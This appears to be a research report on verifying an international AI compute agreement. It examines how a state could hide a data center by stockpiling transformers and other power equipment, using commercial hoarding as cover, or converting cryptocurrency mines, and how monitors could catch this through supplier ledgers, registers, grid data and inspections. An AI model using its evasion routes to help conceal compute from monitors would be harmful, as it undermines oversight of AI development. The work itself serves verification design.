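Transformers keep well in storage, and their service lives are measured in decades. *Mind the gap*, by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske of Wood Mackenzie, cites a US Department of Energy finding that 55 percent of the distribution transformers in service are more than 33 years old. The main danger in storage is moisture, which damages the paper insulation around the windings, so owners keep the tank sealed and filled with oil or dry gas, and check it regularly. A substation transformer can weigh 100 tonnes or more, so it needs a firm base and heavy transport each time it is moved. Pad-mounted units are built to stand outdoors, and the reference project's 80 to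 110 would fit in less than half a hectare.

Changes in chip design hardly affect a substation transformer, but it has to match the grid voltage at its site. A unit made for a 220-kilovolt line won't work on a 110-kilovolt one, so a state that orders early must either know roughly where it will build or order a design with several voltage settings. The voltage rating of a missing transformer can therefore help monitors decide which parts of the grid to search.

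Switchgear needs a dry indoor space, usually with small heaters to prevent condensation. Its breakers need occasional operation and lubrication, and the electronic relays that control them can become hard to repair or update. Storing it for a few years should still be manageable. Medium-voltage switchgear suits any generation of chips, but equipment closer to the racks may not. Nvidia plans to supply future racks with 800-volt direct current, and power distribution units made for today's alternating current would be of little use for those racks.

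Cooling equipment is a riskier purchase. Seals dry out, and compressors and fans can seize if nobody turns them, so manufacturers often require a maintenance routine when a chiller sits idle for more than about six months. The right cooling equipment also depends more on the choice of chip. An air-cooled H100 cluster needs cold air, while the newest liquid-cooled racks can run on much warmer water and may need few chillers or none. A builder that guesses wrong could be left with equipment that doesn't suit its chips. This risk is smaller for an evader whose chips also date from before the agreement, because it knows what it has to cool. Cooling equipment also has one of the shortest lead times, so the evader can order it late in the talks.

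Batteries have the shortest shelf life. Lead-acid batteries, which are common in backup systems, lose charge in storage and need recharging about every six months to avoid permanent damage. Lithium-ion batteries last longer but still age in storage, and storing them in bulk creates a fire risk. A stockpiler would do best to buy batteries last or design the site without them.

Warranties for this kind of equipment commonly end 12 months after start-up or 18 months after shipment, whichever comes first, so equipment stored for two years would have no warranty left when it is first used. A government can accept that risk, but if a large transformer fails, the owner may need the manufacturer's help, and the request would link an old serial number to a working site.

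The cost of leaving the equipment idle is modest. The reference project would cost about $1.8 billion without its servers and network. Linesight puts equipment with long lead times at 35 to 40 percent of capital spending on projects of this type, which gives $630 million to $720 million if that spending excludes servers. McKinsey's *Beyond compute* puts power distribution and cooling at about 15 percent of all spending on data-center equipment, including computers, which gives a separate estimate of about $690 million. With financing at 8 percent a year, a stock worth $700 million would cost $56 million a year to hold, or 1 percent of the project's total cost.

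Rising prices have offset much of that. Linesight's cost indices for the main types of equipment rise by 8 to 19 percent between early 2024 and late 2026, or about 3 to 6.5 percent a year, so the owner of a stockpile would have lost little by waiting. Prices could fall after an agreement that ended the boom, but a loss on transformers would hardly deter a state that wanted a secret data center.

### Commercial hoarding as cover

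Many companies now buy equipment long before they need it. According to The Next Web, some utilities order speculatively and pay to reserve factory slots well before a project has approval. NRECA's *NEXT Conference Co-ops Share Insights on Managing Supply Chain Challenges* quotes Jeremy Woeste of Basin Electric Power Cooperative as saying that the cooperative used to complete 40 to 60 percent of a project's planning before joining the line for equipment. Woeste said the wait for high-voltage transformers had grown from two years during the pandemic to five. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract with Microsoft that they will serve.

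Analysts also suspect that some buyers place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the extras later. An early order with no confirmed site, or one that is later cancelled, is therefore normal commercial behavior. If hoarding raised the share of innocent substation orders that match no known site from the 10 percent assumed earlier to 30 percent, the monitor would have to investigate about 188 innocent orders for each order from a hidden project, up from 63.

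This cover is strongest before the agreement and should weaken afterwards. A utility with spare transformers has little reason to refuse to show them to an inspector. Commercial stocks also get used. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* describes how utilities stockpiled pole-top transformers, the small units that serve houses, in 2022 and 2023. They then needed fewer new ones, and lead times came down. If an agreement ended the rush to build data centers, companies would have less reason to hold extra equipment, and a large transformer stored for years would be harder to explain.

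### Earlier cases of buying ahead of a restriction

The closest precedent involves the same equipment. A US law of July 2025 ended tax credits for most solar and wind projects that did not begin construction by July 4, 2026, which gave developers a year to start. In August 2025, the US Treasury removed an option that had let large projects qualify just by spending 5 percent of their cost. Developers then had to show physical work. Canary Media's *Solar and wind try to navigate Trump’s obstacle course for tax credits* describes them signing expensive contracts for custom equipment such as main power transformers. pv magazine (2025) reported on a supplier that sold transformers for this purpose, and explained that work on a transformer in a distant factory could count as the start of construction.

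US developers rushing to qualify may safe-harbor 240 GW DC of solar modules, according to TaiyangNews' *US Developers May Safe-Harbor 240 GW DC Solar Modules*, though projects could still lose their eligibility. The engineering firm Enertis Applus+ checked 2,628 components for more than 160 project sites between late 2024 and early 2026, according to PV Tech's *Race to July 2026*. More than 1,800 were radiators and oil tanks for step-up transformers. Anne Loomis, a tax lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *US Solar Developers Are Getting Creative* (2026), pointed out that factories could make only a limited number of transformers by the deadline.

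With a year's notice, solar developers could order transformers and get work started on parts of them, but factory capacity limited how many could be finished. This supports the timing calculation. The comparison is weaker on secrecy, because solar developers wanted inspectors to document their purchases so that they could get tax credits. Even so, Enertis Applus+ often found problems at manufacturers that threatened the evidence, so monitors should expect gaps in factory records even when the buyer cooperates.

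Buyers can stockpile equipment when governments tighten controls in stages, as China did with chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML's sales to China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. The United States had tightened its export controls in October 2022, and the Netherlands required licenses for more of ASML's machines from September 2023. Not all of the increase was stockpiling, since ASML said that it was partly catching up on older orders, and many of the machines were for less advanced chips that the controls did not cover. A monitor would also find it hard to distinguish a backlog from a stockpile in transformer purchases. Those purchases would be harder to track, because about 130 manufacturers can make a transformer above 100 MVA, whereas ASML's accounts show most of the trade in its type of machine.

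Chinese companies also bought high-bandwidth memory for AI chips before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. Reuters reported four months earlier that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling it, and that China had accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of its AI processors. The companies expected controls and bought well before any official announcement, and a state planning a hidden data center could do the same. However, memory is far easier to stockpile than power equipment because it is small and standardized and needs little more than a dry room.

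From 2005, the Montreal Protocol banned the production and import of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, in developed countries, with exemptions for certain uses. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, American companies still held about 13,000 tonnes at the end of 2004, half of what the country had used in 1991. The stock was legal because the protocol limits production and trade, not the use of existing supplies. In 1997, the protocol's members had agreed to allow production for the most important exempted uses only where existing stocks were insufficient. An AI agreement could similarly require a state to use its declared stock of power equipment before its declared data centers can buy more.

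The American companies reported their stocks to a regulator, which a state preparing a hidden data center would not do. Farmers also use up methyl bromide, and by the end of 2008 the American stock had fallen by about two-thirds, whereas a well-kept transformer can remain in reserve for decades.

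## Reconstructing purchases made before the agreement

The main way to counter stockpiling is to require each state to declare what it already has, then check the declaration against old records. For a substation transformer, the baseline declaration would list the manufacturer, serial number, rating, voltage, location, and whether the unit is in service, in storage or on order. Arms control treaties have used such lists for a century. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties provided inventories of their largest warships. Their draft requires a register of AI chips within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and an update at least every 90 days. It has no register for transformers, but the same format would suit them.

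### How far back to look

The look-back period is the time before the agreement for which suppliers and owners must produce records. It must be longer than the longest lead time, or it will miss units still in the factory when the agreement takes effect. High-voltage transformers can take 208 weeks to deliver, so four years is the minimum.

The records should also reach back to when a state might first have expected an agreement. Suppose that was a year before the talks, the talks lasted a year and a half, and ratification took four years, roughly as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Monitors would then need six and a half years of records, and ten years would leave a reasonable margin. They would have little reason to go back much further for purchases made specifically for AI, because Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022 and few buyers would have ordered power equipment for a cluster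 of such chips before about 2020.

Each extra year of records adds work. In the earlier example, a large economy had about 50 unexplained orders for substation transformers a year, so ten years of records would leave about 500 to query. An office that handles one a week would need ten years to clear them, so the monitor would need a much larger staff at the start than later. As with new orders, the monitor could shorten the list by looking for unexplained cooling equipment at the same sites.

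### Matching the records

The monitor would start with the manufacturers' sales ledgers, which list the buyer, rating, serial number and delivery address of each large unit. Factory test reports record measurements made before shipping, such as a large transformer's electrical losses and impedance. An inspector can repeat some of these measurements on site to check that the unit matches its nameplate. Customs entries list the date, weight, value and consignee but rarely include serial numbers, so they are mainly useful for finding shipments missing from the ledgers.

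The monitor would then match each unit to a place, using the declarations, electric utilities' equipment lists and satellite images of substations. A transformer that is in a ledger but at no known site may be in a hidden stockpile, while one that is at a known site but in no ledger points to a supplier the monitor has missed. The monitor would follow up each mismatch as it would an unexplained new order.

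Comparing national totals would be much easier, but much too coarse. If a country has 20,000 large transformers and its count of scrapped units is off by 1 percent of that number, the error is 200 units, while the reference project needs only two to four. Only matching individual units can detect so small a number.

### States that import and states that manufacture

How well this works depends on who holds the records.

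| Record | State that imports its transformers | State that makes its own |
|---|---|---|
| Sales ledgers and test reports | With manufacturers abroad | With domestic firms that the state may own or control |
| Customs entries | In both countries | None for the finished unit |
| Payments | Often through foreign banks | Domestic banks |
| Delivery | Foreign shippers and a port | Domestic road and rail |

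China is the extreme case of a manufacturing state. Science and Technology Daily's *Chinese Power Equipment Gains Global Traction* (2026) reports that China has about 3,000 transformer makers and controls the whole value chain. Most of these firms must make small units, since Christoffersen found only 196 manufacturers worldwide of transformers above 10 MVA. But if the parts are domestic too, monitors can't even use component imports to estimate how many transformers a factory has built.

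Transformer exports from China offer a partial check on factories' ledgers. The main importers are in Southeast Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to Yicai Global's *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom*. Customers there have serial numbers and test reports from some of the factories that also supply the Chinese market. Suppose a factory numbers its units in order and a foreign customer holds number 460. If the factory's ledger accounts for only 430 units up to that number, 30 are missing from it. The check doesn't work for factories that don't export or that number their products in some other way.

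The same trade makes China important for checking other countries, because a monitor verifying a Gulf state's purchases might need a Chinese company's records. China could provide its export records but withhold its domestic ones, so the agreement should require both.

### South Africa's past uranium production

South Africa enriched its own uranium, so it is the closest precedent for a state that makes the monitored item itself. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in September 1991. South Africa declared its nuclear material six weeks later, and inspections began in November.

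The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the first check, which lasted until August 1992. Inspectors audited the enrichment plants' accounts, compared them with operating logs and electricity use, and measured the uranium. Many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require states to keep them for only five years. The inspectors found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but their figures for uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, did not balance at either enrichment plant. South Africa also withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers.

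In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The 1992 report had not mentioned a weapons program. The program's factory had returned its highly enriched uranium before the agreement took effect, so the declared stock was consistent with the records. Inspectors had also visited a site in the Kalahari desert and found no sign of nuclear testing. South Africa had dug two test shafts there and apparently never used them. The audit could check how much uranium the country had but did not reveal what it had been for.

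Officials finished destroying most of the program's classified documents the day before the announcement. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), inspectors used the surviving papers, interviews with staff and the identification numbers on weapon components to reconstruct what had happened. They concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied to the program had been returned. They could not reach the same conclusion about natural and depleted uranium, because managers had regarded it as ordinary metal and kept no records of transfers. Monitors should expect a similar problem with pad-mounted transformers and other cheap equipment.

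By September 1993, the IAEA had carried out 22 inspection missions in South Africa and examined many thousands of records. It had resolved most of the discrepancy at the plant that made weapons-grade uranium, but had not yet explained the discrepancy at the other plant. South African History Online dates the IAEA's confirmation that the weapons had been dismantled to August 1994, 33 months after inspections began. It took this long even though the government let inspectors visit every place they asked to see.

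### Supplier records in Iraq

Iraq imported much of what it needed for its weapons programs, and its government was far less cooperative. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked the declarations until 1998, and its successor, UNMOVIC, took over.

*Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (UNMOVIC, 2005) counts more than 200 foreign suppliers of critical items between the mid-1970s and 1990, and about 80 branches of foreign banks that handled the payments. When other countries tightened export controls in the 1980s, Iraq also tried to stockpile excessive quantities of some items. But the purchases had left traces with so many organizations, inside and outside the country, that inspectors could find evidence of them despite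 Iraq's efforts at concealment.

Supplier records worked best for missiles. Iraq declared that it had imported 819 missiles of the banned types, and the only confirmed supplier gave inspectors its delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other parts. Inspectors combined these with Iraqi documents and excavated wreckage. By November 1997, after more than six years, they had accounted for 817 of the missiles (UNSCOM, 1999). They had much less success with missiles that Iraq had made itself. Iraq said that it had destroyed seven of these, but inspectors found no remains and could not establish how many major parts Iraqi factories had produced. Like the imported missiles, large transformers can be counted and have serial numbers, but inspectors would have the same difficulty accounting for any that a state made itself.

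Growth media, the nutrients used to cultivate bacteria, were harder to trace because they are a bulk material that hospitals also use. Iraq imported about 39 tonnes in 1988, although its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. It said the purchase was a mistake. UNSCOM (1995) reported in April of that year that about 17 tonnes were still missing. Iraq claimed it had lost these in riots and presented delivery papers that it later admitted having "recreated".

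UNSCOM wrote to several governments in December 1994 to ask about sales to Iraq. According to press reports summarized by the news agency JTA, Israel supplied documents on a British company's sale of 10 tons of growth media. The supplier records helped force Iraq to admit to an offensive biological program in July 1995, seven months after the letters but more than four years after the UN first demanded a declaration. In August, the general who had run Iraq's weapons programs fled to Jordan, which led Iraq to reveal much more.

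Iraq had also said it had destroyed all documents on its banned programs. That August, inspectors found more than half a million pages in a locked chicken house on a farm. UNSCOM (1995) reported in October that the new documents showed at least $100 million in undeclared purchases for Iraq's main chemical weapons site. Four years of inspections had not uncovered these purchases, partly because some supplier governments were unwilling to disclose how they had helped Iraq. In January 1999, UNSCOM was still waiting for several of them to reply.

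UNMOVIC reports that Iraq knew inspectors had obtained information from some suppliers but did not know exactly what they had, so in many cases it named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of. To gain the same advantage, monitors of an AI agreement should collect the manufacturers' ledgers before states submit their declarations, and keep the contents confidential.

### Secondhand units, lost records and older purchases

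If the first buyer resold a transformer, the monitor has to trace it through dealers and later owners, any of whom may have shut down or kept poor records. Iraq took most of its equipment for making biological agents from facilities that had bought it for legitimate purposes, so the sales records alone would not have raised suspicion.

Owners may also claim to have scrapped a unit. UNSCOM could test such claims by digging up missile engines, and it identified the remains of 83 of the 85 imported missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own. Scrapped transformers seldom leave remains, because dealers melt down the copper and steel. For future disposals, an agreement could adapt a rule proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would count a broken AI chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Monitors checking past disposals would have to rely on scrap dealers' receipts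 and oil disposal records, many of which will be missing.

The agreement should require companies to preserve their records from the day of signature, since they will otherwise destroy many of them in the normal course of business. A missing file is poor evidence of cheating, because a utility that can't find the paperwork for a 12-year-old transformer probably lost it by accident. The monitor has much better grounds for an inspection if one state's manufacturers have all lost their ledgers for the same two years.

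Sales records from the look-back period don't cover equipment bought earlier, and a state could take a working transformer that old from a power station or factory. The best protection is to have large owners list every unit they hold, whatever its age, and have monitors inspect a random sample. Monitors would then at least know which old units existed when the agreement began, and could ask about any that later disappeared.

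### Staged deadlines

A monitoring agency could not check all of this at once, so the agreement might set deadlines by site size. Scher and colleagues outline such a schedule for chips. States would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and all clusters above 16 within two years. This is looser than their draft treaty, which gives states 120 days for everything.

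The argument for staging is that a few large data centers hold most AI chips, so monitors could secure the majority within days and use the remaining time to hire and train people for the harder cases. Baker's finding that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones gives this some support. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach might give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centers.

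The size of this risk depends on how the chips are distributed. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents in one building would have to declare them on the first day, but it would have up to two years if the same chips were in 1,000 separate clusters of 100. The draft treaty forbids states to split up clusters to avoid the rules, but an inspector who found undeclared chips in a warehouse on day 50 would have to show that someone had split them up on purpose. If all chips had to be declared by a single early deadline, the failure to declare them would itself be a violation.

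Staging is less risky for substation transformers, which are few and very hard to move unnoticed. From the first day, the agreement could require at least 14 days' notice of any move, as Scher and colleagues propose for chips. Manufacturers could submit their ledgers and open orders within a month, and owners could declare their large units by day 120. Monitors could leave smaller equipment until they had finished with the large units.

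Checking the declarations would take much longer than submitting them. The first review in South Africa took about nine months, and the count of Iraq's imported missiles took more than six years. If the reference project were already complete when the agreement began, it could exceed even the highest proposed training cap within a year, probably before anyone had traced its transformers. Monitors would have a better chance of tracing the equipment in time if it were still in storage, because the state would have to build the site first. They should therefore begin with the most recent purchases, which have the best surviving records and are the most likely not to have been installed yet.

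## Converting cryptocurrency mines

Even perfect records of past purchases would not reveal a converted cryptocurrency mine, because the original owner bought the electrical equipment for an ordinary business. A mine is a site full of specialized computers that earn bitcoin, or a similar currency, by competing to solve numerical puzzles. These computers can't train AI models, so an evader would have to replace them with AI chips, but the site would already have a large grid connection, a substation and a history of heavy power use day and night.

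### What a mine already has

*From Bitcoin to AI* (Bajarin, 2025) estimates that a new site in a busy market can take four years or more to go from the first grid study to full power. The owner of a working mine has already waited for power and bought the substation transformer, so converting the mine doesn't produce a new transformer order, which is the order monitors would most like to see.

Some mines have far more power than the reference project, which would use at most 210 megawatts. Riot Platforms, an American mining company, has a site at Rockdale, Texas, with a 700-megawatt grid connection, a dedicated water supply and fiber links, according to the trade outlet Bitcoin Magazine.

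### What has to change

The rest of a mine is much less useful. Mining companies build cheaply because an hour without power costs them only an hour's income, whereas companies that rent out AI computing promise customers near-constant service. A hidden site that trains models for its own state has no such customers, so it could accept lower standards than a commercial one.

| Part of the site | Typical mine | Commercial AI site | Minimum for a hidden training site |
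|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection and substation | One or two lines, few transformers | Duplicate lines and transformers | The existing equipment |
| Local transformers and switchgear | Supply 208 to 240 volts | Supply 480 volts or more | The existing equipment, for some older servers |
| Cooling | Fans, for about 10 kilowatts a rack | Liquid, for 50 to 180 kilowatts a rack | Improved air cooling, for older chips |
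| Backup power | Little or none | Batteries, plus generators for 1.2 to 2 times the IT power | None, or a few batteries |
| Building | Light warehouse or containers | Reinforced or new | Reinforcement where racks are heavy |
| Network | Slow links | Fast internal network, several fiber routes | Fast internal network |

The figures for mines and commercial sites come from Bajarin. The last column depends mainly on the choice of chip. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts and gives off roughly as much heat as one mining rack. A mine with 150 megawatts of machines would have about 15,000 racks, enough to hold the reference project's 12,500 servers at one per rack. The operator would still have to supply cooler and cleaner air than mining machines need, and the network would need longer cables. The newest AI racks would be harder to house because, according to Bajarin, anything above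 30 to 40 kilowatts a rack requires liquid cooling, which almost no mine has and which can cost as much to install as building a new site.

A commercial conversion usually replaces the local transformers and switchgear, which for the reference project could mean ordering 80 to 110 pad-mounted transformers. But Nvidia's own H100 servers accept 200 to 240 volts, so an operator with chips of that generation might also be able to keep much of the mine's existing electrical equipment.

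Floor space rarely limits how many AI computers a converted mine can hold. Riot redesigned its planned AI buildings at Corsicana, Texas, for more than 1,000 watts per square foot, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Expands AMD Deal to 50 MW, Cuts Coinbase Loan Rate* (2026). At that density, 150 megawatts of computers would fit in about 14,000 square meters, or two soccer fields. Air-cooled servers need several times more room, but the mining machines they would replace did too. The weight of the racks is a bigger problem, because many mines are lightly framed sheds.

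A mine converted to AI training needs a fast internal network, because the chips in a training cluster exchange data constantly, while mining machines work independently. The switches and cables are specialized, but they are small and come with the chips, so they are hard to track as separate purchases. A fast outside connection is less important, because the operator could bring in training data on disks.

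### Conversions in 2025 and 2026

Mining companies have converted many sites openly, and their reports to investors show how long the work takes. Riot retrofitted an existing building at Rockdale for the chipmaker AMD. It planned to deliver 5 megawatts in January 2026 and all 25 by May, for $89.8 million, or $3.6 million per megawatt, the trade outlet Blockspace reported. Riot finished on time and on budget, according to Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms Signs 241MW Of AI Data Center Leases*. A larger, 191-megawatt project at the same site will take longer, and Riot expects to deliver the first 96 megawatts in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028.

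The larger project will probably cost more per megawatt too. Loadline's *Derate #001* (2026) warns against applying Riot's $3.6 million figure to the rest of Rockdale, since the first phase used existing infrastructure. It contrasts that figure with Barber Lake, where another mining company, Cipher, estimated $9 million to $11 million per megawatt of IT power. At Riot's price, the reference project would cost $540 million without its servers and network. At Cipher's, it would cost $1.35 billion to $1.65 billion, not far below the $1.8 billion for an average new site. An evader who converts a mine might therefore save little money, and the main gains are saving time and avoiding a transformer order.

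By the second quarter of 2024, Core Scientific, one of the largest US cryptocurrency mining companies, had committed to demolishing some of its mining equipment and buildings. By mid-July 2026, customers had leased about 1.1 gigawatts of its AI capacity and were paying for 437 megawatts of it, as Core Scientific (2026) told investors. At its 262-megawatt campus in Denton, Texas, one part was fully operational at 90 megawatts in early 2026 and the first 41-megawatt hall of another had power, according to Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350 MW Capacity, Sees 200 MW Billing*. The company's chief executive, Adam Sullivan, has since said that customers want a site ready in 12 to 14 months and that Core Scientific could meet that schedule by starting work early (MarketBeat, 2026).

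IREN, an Australian company, comes closest to what an evader would want because it puts air-cooled AI chips into halls built for mining. The Canadian business news site The Logic reports that IREN is converting all three of its mines in British Columbia. Work at the Prince George mine was under way in the summer of 2025, according to AllMind's *IREN Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. A later call transcript on Equibles shows that by early 2026 the halls for air-cooled Nvidia B200 and B300 chips were complete, with the last deliveries still to come. The conversion therefore took somewhat more than half a year. By then, IREN was also removing mining machines at the other two sites.

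In late 2025, IREN planned to install 40,000 more chips at those two sites, Mackenzie and Canal Flats, by the end of 2026. A transcript on the brokerage site Futu describes the plan as unusually cheap because it uses existing buildings. A B200 has about 2.3 times the rated speed of an H100, so 40,000 B200s would equal about 90,000 H100s. Two ordinary mines could then hold nearly the whole reference project. The plan may be running late. IREN has pushed a revenue goal for its AI business into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Three Brokerages Lower IREN Price Targets After AI Cloud Revenue Jump* (2026).

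British Columbia's cold climate probably makes air cooling easier, but a cold climate isn't essential. In May 2026, IREN (2026) announced a contract to run air-cooled chips for Nvidia in 60 megawatts of existing halls at Childress, Texas.

### How many mines would be suitable

Some mines are too remote or too lightly built for AI. A pessimistic assumption is that only 20 percent of a typical miner's capacity is suitable and that 90 percent of the infrastructure there needs replacing.

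The 90 percent figure is plausible. Core Scientific's *Form 10-Q/A* corrects the company's accounts, which still included $124.7 million of assets that the company had committed to demolish. Bajarin estimates that a mine costs a few hundred thousand dollars per megawatt to build, compared with $6 million to $8 million for a liquid-cooled AI site. Even if a builder could reuse everything in a mine that cost $400,000 per megawatt, it would be worth only 5 to 7 percent of the cost of the AI site. But the small part that a builder can keep includes the substation, so monitors can take little reassurance from the 90 percent figure.

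The 20 percent figure fits Riot better than IREN or Core Scientific. Riot has leased at least 241 megawatts to AI customers. Adding 40 percent for cooling and losses brings that to about 20 percent of its 1.7 gigawatts of power capacity, though it is still looking for customers. IREN is converting all its mines in British Columbia, and Core Scientific says it is repurposing its remaining mines as circumstances allow. These companies probably have better sites than most, so the figure may still hold for small, remote mines, although a hidden operator could accept sites that paying customers would reject.

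If only 20 percent of mining capacity is suitable for conversion, a state would need about 750 megawatts of mines to get the reference project's 150 megawatts. If the 20 percent applies to a mine's total power, the state would need 900 to 1,050 megawatts, because some of that power goes to cooling and losses. If it found mines that were entirely suitable, it would need only 180 to 210 megawatts.

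The United States has much more than that. The Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) lists 137 mines found through company reports, news articles and trade publications. EIA could establish the maximum power use of 101 of them, which total 10,275 megawatts, or about 102 megawatts each. Two mines of that average size could power the reference project. Even if only 20 percent of the 10,275 megawatts were suitable, that would be 2,055 megawatts, enough for about ten such projects.

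Much less is known about other countries. EIA cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimate that bitcoin mining worldwide drew 19 gigawatts in January 2024, with a possible range of 9 to 44. The United States had about 38 percent of the world's mining in January 2022, the latest month with published figures at the time. If that share still held in 2024, mines elsewhere drew almost 12 gigawatts. The same Cambridge figures gave China about 21 percent, or 4 gigawatts of the 2024 total, despite its 2021 crackdown on mining, and Kazakhstan about 13 percent. These shares are old, and miners can disguise their location online, but several countries probably have the 750 megawatts.

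### What a hidden operator could do without

Commercial AI customers expect a site to be available 99.98 to 99.995 percent of the time, according to Bajarin. That allows between 26 minutes and 1 hour 45 minutes of downtime a year. Bajarin also warns that one power fluctuation can crash a training run that has lasted days and corrupt the results. Saving copies of the model regularly limits the loss to the work done since the last copy.

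The cost of doing without backup can be estimated. Suppose a site has *n* power failures in a month of 730 hours. Each lasts *o* hours, restarting takes *r* hours, and the operator saves a copy every *c* hours. On average, a failure destroys half an interval of work, so the lost share of computing time is:

*n* × (*c*/2 + *r* + *o*) / 730

A site that loses power four times a month for two hours each time, takes an hour to restart and saves its progress every half hour would lose 13 hours a month, or 1.8 percent of its computing time. A training run that needs 100 days of computing would take about 102. With 20 failures a month, which would mean a very poor grid connection, the site would lose 8.9 percent and the run would take 110 days. Brief voltage dips each do less harm but may be more frequent. One a day would waste about 5 percent of computing time, even if power returned at once.

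These delays would hardly deter a state that expects to train in secret for months. Even at good sites, training runs stop often, as Meta's Llama 3 run did. A power failure is worse than most interruptions because it stops every chip at once, and restarting thousands of servers may take more than an hour. Bad power can also damage chips, which an evader could not easily replace if the agreement tracked all new ones. A careful operator would probably buy some batteries or filtering equipment but no generators.

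A second transmission line is even easier to give up. Bajarin notes that a line can take years to permit and build, and a hidden operator would have to explain to the utility why a mine needed it. Poor cooling is harder to tolerate, because overheated chips slow down or switch off. Cooling equipment is therefore the part of a conversion most likely to require a large new purchase.

### The electricity pattern of a mine

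A mine usually runs near full power until electricity becomes too expensive. The bitcoin network pays out about 450 new coins a day. If all miners draw 19 gigawatts, they use 456,000 megawatt-hours a day and earn almost a thousandth of a bitcoin per megawatt-hour. Core Scientific sold about 1,900 bitcoins for $175 million in early 2026, according to Rallies, or roughly $92,000 each. At that price, an average mine would earn $91 per megawatt-hour and would lose money whenever power cost more. The break-even power price would be higher for efficient machines and lower for old ones.

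AI chips earn far more than mining machines from the same electricity. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and accounts for 1.5 kilowatts, it earns over $1,300 per megawatt-hour, about 15 times as much as the average mining machine. Its owner therefore has little reason to switch it off when electricity prices rise.

Many miners also accept payment to use less power when the grid is short. EIA describes a Texas program that enrolled large customers with as much as 1,530 megawatts of demand, with miners among the main participants. If a mine stops shutting down on hot afternoons, it has probably changed its business or its electricity contract. The grid operator already has the data to notice this and can check whether the mine cuts its power use during a price spike.

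The test has limits. A mine with a fixed-price contract may never have responded to prices. A hidden operator could also copy the old mine's pattern by pausing training during price spikes. If the mine was off 5 percent of the time, this would extend training by about 5 percent. Mines that take electricity directly from a power plant may not appear in grid data at all. EIA was able to follow five small US plants with mines because the plants reported how much electricity they generated and how much they used on site.

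### Other traces of a conversion

A site that keeps drawing power after it stops mining is more suspicious than one that ignores prices. Monitors would need records for the individual site to detect this, because the change would be too small to see in the worldwide mining total. A 200-megawatt mine accounts for about 1 percent of the network. Miners find about 4,320 blocks (batches of transactions) in a month, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 1.5 percent. At the average rate, a 200-megawatt mine should earn nearly five bitcoins a day. Most miners receive their earnings through pools, which combine the work of many sites and divide the rewards, so monitors could ask the pool how much it paid the mine and compare that with the expected earnings. The check would be rough because machines differ in efficiency, but it would easily expose a site that had stopped mining altogether.

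An end to mining at a site is weak evidence of conversion by itself, because mining is often unprofitable. Electricity cost Core Scientific 83 percent of its revenue from mining for its own account in the second quarter of 2026, up from 49 percent a year earlier. That revenue fell by almost two-thirds over the same period, partly because the company was converting its sites. IREN's mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million in a single quarter, according to Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*. A monitor would see many mines close and would need to check whether the sites had also stopped drawing power.

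The operator also has to remove the old mining machines. A 200-megawatt mine has more than 50,000 of them, each drawing about 3.5 kilowatts. The operator could sell them, which would put a large batch on the second-hand market, or store them, which would take a lot of space.

What an operator buys for a conversion depends on how much it rebuilds. A liquid-cooled site needs pumps, heat exchangers and cooling towers that a mine operator would never order. Chillers are also suspicious at a site that used fans for years. Koopmanschap and Barten identify cooling equipment as the feature that best separates data centers from other buildings, so it might show up in satellite images even if monitors missed the order. A site like Prince George, where the operator reuses the halls and air cooling, would leave fewer such traces. New buildings are visible too, but a mine operator might add them for innocent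 reasons, and many commercial conversions will look the same as covert ones until someone declares what is inside.

### A register of mines

A register of large mines would let monitors check these scattered clues routinely. It could list each mine above, say, 10 megawatts, with its owner, location, grid connection, substation transformers and approximate number of machines. Operators would report when they expanded, closed or changed the use of a site, and utilities would supply hourly power data. The register would also help with ordinary procurement monitoring by explaining many transformer orders that match no declared data center.

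There are few enough mines for inspectors to visit each one several times a year. If mines in other countries are about as large as American ones, the 137 on EIA's list and the US share of 38 percent imply about 360 worldwide. The visits could be short, since mining machines look nothing like AI servers. The fastest conversions described above took about five months or more, so an inspector who came every three months would probably catch one in progress. The visits would need to be unannounced and cover every building, because the operator of a large mine could keep some machines running while replacing the others with AI chips.

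Building the register would be harder than checking it. EIA had both location and capacity for only 52 of the 137 American mines. The news site Truthout explains that small mines are often exempt from local permits and move to find cheap power, while private contracts with utilities hide the electricity use of larger ones. EIA won emergency approval for a compulsory survey in January 2024 but abandoned it within weeks. Mining companies had sued, and the agency agreed to destroy the data it had collected, according to *The Federal Government Still Does Not Know How Much Electricity Crypto Mining Uses*. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still discussed better tracking only as an option for the federal government. An agreement would therefore have to require states to collect this information, and the United States would probably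 need a new law to do so.

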